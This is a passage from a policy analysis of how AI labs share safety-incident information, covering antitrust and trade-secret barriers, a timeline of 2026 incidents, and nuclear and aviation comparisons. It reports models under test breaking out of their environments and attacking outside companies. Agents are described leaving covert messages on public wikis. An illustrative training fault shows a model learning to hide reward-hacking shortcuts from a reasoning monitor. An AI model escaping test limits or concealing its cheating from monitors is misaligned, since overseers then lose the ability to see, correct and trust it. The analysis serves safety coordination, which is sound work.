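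The sponsors also tried to add the exemption to the defence bill, which Congress normally passes every year. The Senate's official record shows that Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the exemption had become part of the bill, but it described the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived the later negotiations. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that members of Congress were still arguing over other parts of the bill in mid-November. Congress does not appear to have enacted the exemption by early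 December 2026.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

The case for an exemption rests on the time it takes to get a legal answer more than on what the law forbids. Just Security describes a researcher who finds a risk that may affect other labs' models and needs a lawyer's approval to contact a counterpart. The legal analysis depends heavily on the facts, so it takes time, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. Getting approval may be even harder at start-ups with few lawyers. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, which removed one source of reassurance. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, whereas Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the July incidents in about six weeks.

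Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified to Congress that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", as quoted by Just Security.

This evidence comes mainly from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. The article also relies on off-the-record remarks by lab employees, and nobody seems to have counted the exchanges that lawyers stopped. A lab that wants to keep safety knowledge to itself may use antitrust law as an excuse. The self-driving car employees interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues mainly described crash data as a competitive asset, and an antitrust exemption would not change that.

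OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a more relaxed view and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, which gives this view some support. Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. That explanation is speculative, since both companies also had commercial reasons to protect unreleased models. Lehane's statement also doesn't bind a court. A company may feel safe negotiating safety standards through its senior lawyers but still forbid its engineers to call a rival.

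Antitrust specialists are divided too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of unnamed contributors in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed an exemption but admitted that not having one might discourage useful cooperation. A third preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

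The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are much more suspect than an exchange about a past incident, so objections to exempting joint delays don't necessarily apply to exempting information sharing. But the difference also weakens the case for a new law, because ordinary incident information is already fairly safe to share. For alerts and indicators, a clear statement like the 2014 one might satisfy most lawyers. Labs that wanted to halt a type of test together would have much more reason to seek an exemption.

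No such statement had appeared by August 2026, although the agencies had asked for comments on replacing the withdrawn guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the FTC, had dissented from the decision to withdraw them. Felstead takes his dissent as a hint that the agency might be willing to write new ones, but a vote to keep general guidelines is weak evidence of how Ferguson would view cooperation between AI labs.

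### Trade secrets and the duty of confidence

Even a complete antitrust exemption would not let an engineer discuss an employer's secrets. Under US federal law, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A monitor's design, a set of transcripts or a training method could qualify. The first condition gives labs a reason to discourage casual talk, because a company that lets its staff discuss a method freely with outsiders may lose the right to protect it.

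Even if the fact that an incident happened is not a trade secret, an employment contract can forbid staff to mention it. This affects informal contact most. In an official exchange, the lab can authorise the disclosure and first ask the other side to sign a confidentiality agreement. An employee talking to a friend at a conference has no authority to disclose the employer's information, however important the warning. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, over alleged sharing with an outside safety organisation, showed staff that they could lose their jobs over such an accusation.

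The receiving lab also takes a risk, because a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that the person who revealed it was breaking a duty of confidence. The lab's lawyers may therefore tell an engineer who is hearing a warning to end the conversation, or keep that engineer away from related work. The warning could then fail to reach the team that needs it.

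People who change jobs face a similar limit. California courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and new employees can bring their general skills, but not the old lab's files or secrets. An engineer who has learned to recognise a misleading transcript can use that skill at the new lab, but may not be free to describe the incident they learned it from.

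Federal trade secret law protects whistleblowers who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it gives no equivalent protection for warning a competitor. An employee who believes that a rival is about to repeat a dangerous mistake may therefore be safer telling the government than telling the rival's staff, even if they could fix the problem the same day.

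Without confidentiality rules, a lab would have less reason to invest in better monitors, and staff could pass valuable training methods to a competitor under the label of safety. Labs can also relax these rules themselves, which they can't do with antitrust law. Before an incident occurs, they could sign a confidentiality agreement that names the staff and subjects it covers. But incident records may contain the secrets of a contractor, a customer or a company that the model attacked, and the lab can't give permission to share those on their behalf.

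### When a warning becomes evidence

A lab that sends a rival its diagnosis of an incident creates a document that an injured customer's lawyers may later demand. If the lab's own lawyers directed the investigation, the findings may be privileged, meaning that an opponent in court normally can't obtain them. Sharing them with a competitor will often end that protection. A lab's lawyers may therefore accept a two-line alert but object to a detailed diagnosis.

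Receiving a warning also carries legal risk. A lab that ignores one may look careless if the same fault later causes harm, but investigating may uncover an incident that the lab has to report. California, for instance, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer not to hear about a rival's problem, although this would leave the lab exposed to the fault.

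The Frontier Model Forum's worry that sharing could trigger a duty to report may become more pressing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a pending measure that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, though none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. New duties could make labs more guarded with each other, but they could also make labs more open, because a lab that has already reported an incident to the authorities has less to lose by telling a rival.

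The Banks–Schiff bill would do little about these fears. It would keep companies' notices about joint delays from the public, but its exemption applies only to antitrust law. It would not protect companies from customers' lawsuits, trade secret claims or reporting duties. The 2015 act went further and protected private organisations from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat indicators, provided they followed its rules.

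### What legal review does to a tie

Legal review slows every kind of contact, but it causes the longest delays when people need to talk repeatedly. Suppose a lawyer takes three working days to approve each message to a rival. An alert needs one approval, so it arrives three working days late. If a diagnosis takes 12 exchanges, as in the earlier toy calculation, the approvals alone take 36 working days, or more than seven weeks. By then the investigators may have changed their minds. The engineers may also stop asking follow-up questions, or put so many into one message that the answers become hard to understand.

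A lab can avoid most of this delay by approving a whole conversation instead of each message. The lawyers would agree in advance who may talk, on which subjects, and what they must leave out. With a single approval, the 12 exchanges would be delayed by three days in total, the same as the alert. The tie would become more formal, but it could still have high bandwidth. But lawyers can only approve subjects they can foresee, and an investigation often turns up something nobody expected.

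Competition authorities have good reason to be wary of calls between engineers at rival labs. A two-hour call may leave no record, whereas investigators can read a written alert years later. One engineer might mention that a monitor won't be ready until March. The rival could conclude that the other lab won't release a new model before then and decide not to hurry with its own. Neither engineer would have proposed anything improper, and an investigator would struggle to prove that the remark affected the rival's release.

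The features that make a tie useful for explaining an incident also make it useful for collusion. People who talk often, trust each other and expect to deal with each other again can keep to an unspoken understanding about prices or release dates. The risk is greater in an industry with few leading companies. Labs could reduce the risk by choosing investigators who don't know the release schedule, keeping notes of each call and having a lawyer join when the discussion turns to costs or delays. But people who test models before release will often know the schedule, and some may be less willing to admit an embarrassing mistake when someone is taking notes.

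## How news of the 2026 test incidents reached other labs

In the summer of 2026, several labs and one government institute found that AI models under security testing had left their test environments and reached outside systems. Their posts, a conference talk and press reports make it possible to work out who told whom, and when. These sources cover public notices and the testers' contact with suppliers and the companies their models had reached well, but contain almost nothing about contact between rival labs.

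| Date | Who told whom | Channel | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, a software supplier | Direct contact | A flaw in a shared tool |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | Public notice | Alert, with the attacker's model unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other | Direct contact | Indicators |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Public notice | Alert, name of the test, early diagnosis |
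| 27 July | Anthropic told its contractor Irregular | Direct contact | Alert |
| 28 July | Hugging Face told the public, with OpenAI's help | Technical report | Diagnosis |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | Shared contractor | Alert |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public | Public notice | Alert, supplier's name, diagnosis |
| 3 August | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told OpenAI | Direct contact | Alert and findings |
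| 5 August | OpenAI told a security conference | Conference talk | Chronology, partial diagnosis |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed a press report | Press statement | Alert, supplier's name |
| 26 August | OpenAI told the public | Technical report | Fuller diagnosis, fixes |

### An alert that named no lab

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face explained what it had repaired, advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model had driven the agent, but thought the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an openly available model that had none.

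Both possibilities suggested a human criminal. A safety team at another lab could reasonably have read the notice as news about hackers and seen no reason to search its own test records. OpenAI read the notice as a customer and, according to its technical report, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI's investigators had found.

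Centola and Macy allow for conclusions that require combining facts from two sources, and this was one of them. The two security teams did not need to be friends to reach it, but they did need a way to compare their indicators quickly.

### Two accounts of how OpenAI found out

Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, described the events at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A reader would probably conclude that OpenAI learned of its own incident from Hugging Face's public notice.

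In its written account, OpenAI gives more credit to its own monitoring. In a post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report adds the alert of 19 July and the comparison of evidence on 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a video of the Black Hat talk to reconstruct nearly the same sequence. In his version, OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

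The accounts may conflict less than they seem. Staff made the discovery after Hugging Face's notice, so "until" could be accurate even if the notice did not reveal the cause. If it had revealed the cause, OpenAI probably would not have waited three days after its first contact to look into the connection. The written version is more precise, and Willison's reading of the talk supports it. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its own monitoring worked, and its first post did not mention that Hugging Face had supplied half of the match.

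### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

News of the incidents had also spread poorly within OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was. On 27 June, responders had traced suspicious traffic to one of the cybersecurity tests, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

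About eight weeks passed between the team's observation and the discovery of 20 July. Everyone involved had the same employer, and no antitrust or trade secret law stopped them from sharing information. They had a search problem in Hansen's sense, because those who had the relevant observation and those who needed it apparently did not know about each other.

A rival lab could therefore have had a close contact at OpenAI and still missed the warning. OpenAI's security leaders did not know the news in June, so a friend among them could not have passed it on then. A friend on the team that watched the agents might have mentioned them as a curiosity, without either person recognising a warning.

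### The joint investigation

When the two companies made contact on 20 July, Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and was reconstructing it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It had first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it switched to running GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. It reported the problem to the providers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models.

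OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, which filled 23 printed pages, according to Fortune (2026). It appeared on 28 July, eight days after the companies matched their evidence. Hugging Face had the records from the servers under attack, while OpenAI had the models' written reasoning and the records from its own network. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both networks.

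The customer relationship had become a high-bandwidth tie within days. But Hugging Face was the victim and could not finish its own investigation without OpenAI. A rival lab that only wanted to avoid the same fault would have had a much weaker claim on the investigators' time, and OpenAI would have had more reason to guard its records.

Other labs could still read the results. OpenAI's update of 28 July identified the flawed software as Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and supplies code packages. OpenAI had reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. By late July, JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, as Willison (2026) noted in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. Any lab that used Artifactory could install the new version without speaking to anyone at OpenAI. JFrog brokered this codified information effectively, but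 release notes are poorly suited to explaining why models had attacked the software.

The fuller diagnosis came on 26 August, 37 days after the companies connected the two incidents. OpenAI reported, for example, that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. A rival using the same test could start by checking the tasks its own models had never solved. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the models' behaviour on the same day. Public documents therefore conveyed much complex knowledge, but only after more than five weeks.

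### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's post of 21 July said the test was ExploitGym, which academics had introduced in May. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given feedback on ExploitGym and helped to run it on their models. Staff at Anthropic and Google could therefore recognise at once that the post was about work like their own.

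Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search it began on 23 July. By the end of the next day, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A stated reason is better evidence of cause than the order of the dates, but it doesn't rule out a private call as well. One would expect a two-day gap if the post alone prompted the search, but a call from OpenAI on 22 July would have produced the same dates.

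Anthropic's staff were reading what OpenAI published. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly praised OpenAI for a separate post about safety problems in models OpenAI used internally, and noted that companies have many incentives not to publish such things. Thezvi quotes his message in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. The message is not evidence that the two labs talked privately.

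Hugging Face's notice had been public for a week when Anthropic began its search, and no lab has reported searching its test records because of the notice. OpenAI's post added that the attacker was a lab's own model under test. The post also received far more publicity, so it is unclear whether the added fact or the publicity made the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that the sender of an alert should specify what kind of organisation ought to check its records, even when the sender knows little else.

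Outside the labs, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reacted much as Anthropic had, and neither organisation needed a close contact at OpenAI to start investigating. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been using public wikis to exchange messages. The foundation then searched its own sites and reported in October that it had found unauthorised activity there too.

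### Irregular's four clients

After Anthropic acknowledged incidents in tests run by the firm Irregular, so did three other Irregular clients, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The same configuration error caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and OpenAI and Google also described a faulty set-up.

| Client | When the client and Irregular exchanged the news | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
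| OpenAI | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not public | 5 August |
| Google | Not public, but Google knew in July | 18 September |

The date in OpenAI's row is the best public evidence that a broker carried a warning. Anthropic told Irregular about its own cases on 27 July and published them on 30 July. In a post about tests by outside firms, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had notified it on 29 July. News of the faulty environment therefore reached a second lab through the contractor before it reached the public.

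Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's own models, as any supplier should tell a customer. Nobody has said whether it mentioned Anthropic at that point. On 4 August, OpenAI added that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other labs, but did not say when or to whom. By then Anthropic had named Irregular publicly, so there was less to keep confidential. Irregular was a broker in the limited sense that one client's discovery may have led it to warn another. There is no evidence that it shared one client's diagnosis with another.

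Irregular may have reviewed its tests because of OpenAI's post of 21 July, as Anthropic did, rather than because of Anthropic's message. The published dates fit either explanation.

A contractor can warn clients about its own equipment more easily than an evaluator can pass on a secret it learned from a client. Irregular could tell every client to check for an open connection without revealing anything about Anthropic. It had a commercial reason to delay, since each warning meant admitting a mistake, but it seems to have acted quickly, at least in OpenAI's case.

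Meta's case is less clear. Mann first reported the incident in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*), citing people familiar with the matter, and Fortune (2026) reported Meta's confirmation. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. If Irregular told Meta at about the same time as it told OpenAI, Meta kept the news to itself for roughly a week. If Meta heard only in August, Irregular took at least five days after Anthropic's message to warn another client with the same problem.

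Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). This diagnosis was useful to other clients because it gave them a reason to check the environment before the model. It also suited Irregular to present several incidents as one known fault. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reported the firm's statement that there were no open issues and that it was preparing a white paper. OpenAI expected the paper to share good practice for running such tests safely, which would give smaller labs some of the lessons without their having to contact Irregular's clients.

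Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's models had reached three companies' systems in May. According to Willison, Google knew by July but did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google explained that the models had done no harm and had stopped each time they realised a target was real. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) described Google as one of the few labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

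At least seven weeks passed between Google's discovery and its public confirmation. Google's reasons for the delay concern the harm done to the three companies, but another lab would have wanted to know about the faulty test even if it had harmed no one. Nobody has said how Google discovered its cases. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the error before Anthropic's review. If Google discovered its cases earlier in July, it had apparently not told Irregular. If it discovered them after the review, Irregular may have warned Google, as it warned OpenAI.

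Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and Google's cases from May, so the tests had gone wrong for at least two clients well before July. Nobody seems to have noticed for most of that time, so more contact between the labs would not have helped until someone had something to report.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so its case did not result from Irregular's error.

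AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. It has not said when it told Anthropic, whose model had done much more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's post on 4 August referred to its rival only as "another lab", while AISI, the government evaluator, named Anthropic in its public report.

AISI tests models from several labs, so it could tell both developers about a single event and compare how their models had behaved. It said it was still investigating with both companies. METR could have an even wider view, because it helped assess OpenAI's incident, was discussing a review with Anthropic at the end of July, and was due to review AISI's incident too.

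### Private warnings and the FMF

All four labs with incidents in Irregular's tests belong to the FMF, so they had an agreement under which they could have warned one another. Anthropic's notice of 30 July and OpenAI's posts of 21 July and 4 August do not mention the FMF or credit a private warning from a rival. No public evidence shows that the FMF or an informal contact carried news of any of these incidents between labs.

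This silence is only weak evidence that no such warning existed. Exchanges under the FMF agreement are normally private, and a company explaining its own accident has little reason to list everyone it called. An employee who heard something from a friend at another lab would have good reason not to write it down. A lab can also know about an incident for a long time without leaving any public trace. Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, and it could have told other FMF members during that time.

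On 4 August, OpenAI promised to bring together other labs, national AI institutes and independent evaluators within weeks to improve how they run risky tests. This might mean existing channels had not handled the subject well, or just that OpenAI wanted a wider group than the FMF's members. The standards-body talks that became public in September were about future rules and do not show who had warned whom in July.

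The FMF could answer much of this question without publishing anything sensitive. It would need to state only the date each member first heard about the error in Irregular's tests and whether the news came from the FMF, Irregular, another lab or the press. If a lab other than Anthropic or OpenAI heard before 30 July, that would be good evidence that a private warning had reached it.

### Sequence and cause

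The disclosures came close together, but each was not necessarily a response to the one before. AISI found its incident through its own security monitoring, a week after OpenAI's post and two days before Anthropic's. Its staff may have been more alert after OpenAI's news, but they did not need it to notice the data leaving their systems. Meta and Google went public after journalists had obtained the story, which explains the timing of their statements but does not show when they first learned of the incidents.

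Irregular's review could also have led to several of the disclosures at once. If the firm checked all its clients' tests in late July, the labs would have learned of their incidents within days of one another, even if no one there had read a rival's post. Journalists who had covered one lab's incident would naturally have asked the other labs too. Of these labs, only Anthropic has said publicly that a rival's disclosure led it to search its own records.

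## Choosing the contact for each piece of incident information

The case for frequent contact suggests that the more complex the information, the stronger the tie labs need to pass it on. Following a single incident can test this rule, because the same event produces both simple and complex information. The incident here is invented, but it resembles real training errors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

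### An invented fault in training

Lab A buys a set of training tasks from an outside supplier. The grader should receive only the model's finished work, but a bug in the supplier's code also sends it the chain of thought. The grader deducts marks whenever the model writes that it is taking a shortcut, such as copying the expected answer into a program instead of calculating it, but gives full marks if the model takes the same shortcut without mentioning it. Over thousands of attempts, Lab A's model learns to hide its shortcuts.

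Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's reasoning had come under this kind of pressure. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning in the first run would have thought the model was improving.

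A lab can find such a fault long before it understands the consequences. Anthropic traced its error to three groups of tasks: operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It still could not say how much the error had changed how its Mythos Preview model reasoned.

Lab A discovers its fault on a Monday. It knows that the supplier has other customers, but not who they are.

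### A contact for each kind of information

The ratings in the table are judgements about this one incident. A different incident could change several of them.

| Information | Complexity | Urgency | Sensitivity | Likely recipients | Best contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Low | High | Medium until public | Every lab that trains reasoning models | Central body, plus any existing contacts |
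| Indicators and test cases | Low to medium | High | Low for a check, high for an attack prompt | Teams that build or check graders | Public post for a check, restricted channel for an attack prompt |
| Supplier's name | Low | High | High | The supplier's other customers | The supplier, then the central body |
| Diagnosis | High | Medium | High | Labs that find the same fault | Temporary working group |
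| Fix and its drawbacks | Medium | Medium | Low for the fix, high for cost and delay | Labs that find the same fault | Written outline, then a call between engineers |
| Skill of detection | High | Low | Medium | Teams that monitor training | Standing tie between matching teams |

The alert needs only two sentences: a grader in Lab A's training could see the model's reasoning, and other labs should check whether theirs can too. It is urgent because a lab with the same fault reinforces the bad habit every day it keeps training. A central body such as the FMF can reach labs where Lab A's staff know nobody. Lab A should also message the people it knows at other labs, in case the official notice goes unread.

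The most useful example is a check that Redwood Research described after Anthropic's error. An engineer takes some of the model's finished attempts, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score them again. If the scores change by more than they normally vary, the grader can probably see the reasoning. A stranger can run this check, and publishing it reveals nothing about how Lab A trains its models.

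Lab A can't send the supplier's name only to the labs that need it, because it doesn't have the customer list. The supplier does, so Lab A should ask the supplier to warn its customers. The supplier may be tempted to wait or play down the problem, so Lab A could set a two-day deadline, after which it would, if its contract allows, give the supplier's name to the central body.

The diagnosis has to explain when the model began to hide its shortcuts and whether it also hid them on tasks with a sound grader. A rival would want to compare the answers with its own training records, so it would have many questions. The answers could reveal which tasks Lab A trains on and in what proportions. Only labs that find the same fault need this much detail, so sharing it with a small group is enough.

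Part of the fix, no longer sending the reasoning to the grader, is easy to describe. Deciding what to do with the model that has already learned to hide things is harder. Retraining it could take weeks, but keeping it may pass the problem on. Redwood Research points out that later models can inherit the habit if a lab uses the faulty model's reasoning to start their training. Engineers could explain this choice on a call, but they would need permission to discuss the delay.

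Detection skill, the ability to notice the next fault, is the least urgent item because Lab A has already given everyone a check for this one. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, Anthropic's training monitor caught about 90% of them, but it did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task. A list of such gaps fits on a page, but learning to suspect a new one probably takes months of comparing cases with people who do the same job.

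### Where the complexity rule goes wrong

The rule gives sensible advice about the diagnosis and the skill of detection, but does badly when information is simple and dangerous. Suppose Lab A's investigators find a sentence that makes the faulty model help with a cyberattack while the model's reasoning looks harmless. The sentence is easy to pass on, so under the rule an acquaintance would be a suitable contact. But an acquaintance could repeat it to anyone, and it might work on other labs' models too. Lab A should send it only to people who have agreed how to store and use it, as FMF members do with their shared collections of jailbreaks. These people need not be close to anyone at Lab A.

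Sharing a complex method does not always require a close relationship. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a way to detect whether a model puts pleasing its grader ahead of doing the intended task. They took versions of a model from different stages of training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader favored and what another authority, such as its users or the law, favored. They then measured whose preferences the model followed and how this changed over training.

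Less than five months later, a participant in a training course tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly available model. vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear, and published the code and results. Someone outside the original team had therefore been able to run a complicated experiment. vigji concluded that Olmo was not a reward seeker, which may well be right, but vigji might also have missed a detail that the original team didn't think to write down. A few questions to that team might settle this, so publication can reduce the need for conversation without removing it.

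Urgency is another problem. If a rival plans to start a long training run on Thursday, Lab A has three days to warn it, which is too little time for strangers to build much trust. But an alert that comes with a check doesn't require much trust, because the rival can run the check on its own grader and see the result. Trust matters more for the diagnosis, where the rival would have to take Lab A's word for what happened.

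Finally, the rule works only if the sender already knows who should receive the information. Lab A doesn't know which labs share its problem, so it can't tell which of its relationships matter. Its closest contact may work at a lab that has never used the supplier, and it may know nobody at the lab with the worst fault. In Hansen's terms, Lab A has to search before it can transfer anything. It can search by sending a broad alert and asking any lab whose grader fails the check to reply.

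### What the ties would cost

Labs could try to avoid the search by keeping a direct tie to every rival. The number of ties among *n* labs is:

*direct ties = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

Linking every pair of labs directly takes 15 ties for six labs and 66 for 12. If each lab deals with a central body instead, the totals fall to 6 and 12. For the table, we assume that a direct tie takes each lab two hours a month, and that a tie to the central body takes three hours a month from the lab and three from the body's staff, who have to check and sort what they receive.

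| | 6 labs | 12 labs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ties | 15 | 66 |
| Hours a month, at 4 per tie | 60 | 264 |
| Ties to a central body | 6 | 12 |
| Hours a month, at 6 per tie | 36 | 72 |

On these assumptions, the two arrangements take the same amount of staff time for four labs, and the central body takes less for any larger number. With 12 labs, each would spend 22 hours a month on its direct ties but only three on the central body. The comparison leaves out the body's lawyers, offices and secure computers, which in a small industry could easily cost more than the saved hours are worth. A warning that reaches one more lab in time might be worth far more than those expenses or the hours saved.

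An incident changes the comparison because explaining a diagnosis takes much longer than keeping in touch. Suppose four rivals find the same fault as Lab A. As in the earlier toy calculation, understanding the diagnosis takes 12 exchanges, each requiring half an hour of each participant's time.

| How the four rivals get the diagnosis | Total hours | Lab A's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate conversations with Lab A | 48 | 24 |
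| Central body learns it, then explains it to each rival | 60 | 6 |
| One working group of five engineers | 30 | 6 |

The central body saves Lab A much work but increases the total hours, because its staff have to understand the diagnosis before they can explain it. If the staff briefed all four rivals at once, the total would fall to 42 hours. The working group takes the fewest hours because everyone hears each answer once. This advantage would shrink if the rivals had very different systems and spent much of the time sitting through one another's questions.

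The central body may also lose detail. If 80% of the useful detail survives each retelling, rivals that hear from Lab A directly get 80%, while those that hear through the central body get 64%. The loss won't be random, because staff who have never trained a model might leave out a fact that seems trivial to them, such as a change in the grader's scoring scale the week before the trouble started. But a central body can notice patterns that no pair of labs would, for example if three members separately report that their models have stopped mentioning shortcuts.

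### Brief alerts and long visits

Nuclear operators use both quick notices and detailed contact. After the Chernobyl accident, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. When a newsworthy event happens at a plant, WANO sends its members' chief executives a short "early notification" explaining what happened, why, and how much it matters. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), this helps them judge whether the event is relevant to their own plants. The notice amplifies what the affected operator has already said in public, so it is quicker to approve than a confidential warning would be. However, it can't alert anyone to an event the operator has kept quiet.

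WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes several kinds of longer follow-up documents, from briefing sheets for staff about to do a particular job to detailed analyses of a single event. The reports on the most significant events and trends contain recommendations that WANO expects its members to carry out. WANO supplements these reports with workshops, which Dixon describes in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris*, and each report also comes with a summary and training material.

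Staff from other operators then visit the plant to check, among other things, whether it has acted on the recommendations. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described these peer reviews in Nuclear Engineering International after taking part in one in 2013. A team leader brings up to 25 experienced people, who receive a package of documents about six months beforehand. They spend at least ten long working days on site, watching people work, interviewing them and comparing findings at a daily meeting. The plant assigns someone in each area to answer their questions. A full team of 25 therefore spends at least 250 person-days on the visit, not counting preparation or the plant staff's time. WANO repeats the review every four years, with a smaller follow-up after two.

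Only the plant's owner and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Kovynev explains that if their conversations became public, staff would say less, and what they said would be less useful. A review is a high-bandwidth tie that depends on confidentiality and a clear procedure, and the visitors may never have met their hosts.

US airlines combine meetings with shared data. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) began in 2007 with four airlines and had 46 by its fifteenth anniversary, according to MITRE's *pioneering partnership celebrates 15 years advancing aviation safety*. Participants meet behind closed doors twice a year at InfoShare, Business Aviation Insider reports. When someone there describes a problem, ASIAS can search its pooled data for signs of it elsewhere. An AI lab could similarly describe its faulty grader at a closed meeting, and the other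 labs could then search their own training records for the same fault.

AI labs might not tolerate a full nuclear-style visit, because the visitors would work for competitors and see how the lab trains its models. But WANO's reviewers do not evaluate the plant's design or recommend changes to it. Visitors to an AI lab could likewise examine how it checks its graders without seeing its training methods. Four people could visit for three days, which would take 12 person-days, compared with 250 or more for a full nuclear-style visit.

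The nuclear industry also has incentives that AI labs may lack. Its US body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has close links to the industry's mutual insurer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. The FMF has no comparable power over its members. But the paper argues that AI companies, like nuclear operators, share a reputation, so one catastrophe could harm them all.

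Some nuclear companies are not persuaded by shared reputation either. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said through an adviser that it was too early to commit fully, and an industry consultant said that newcomers tend to question any expense that doesn't directly add to profit. AI start-ups could reason the same way.

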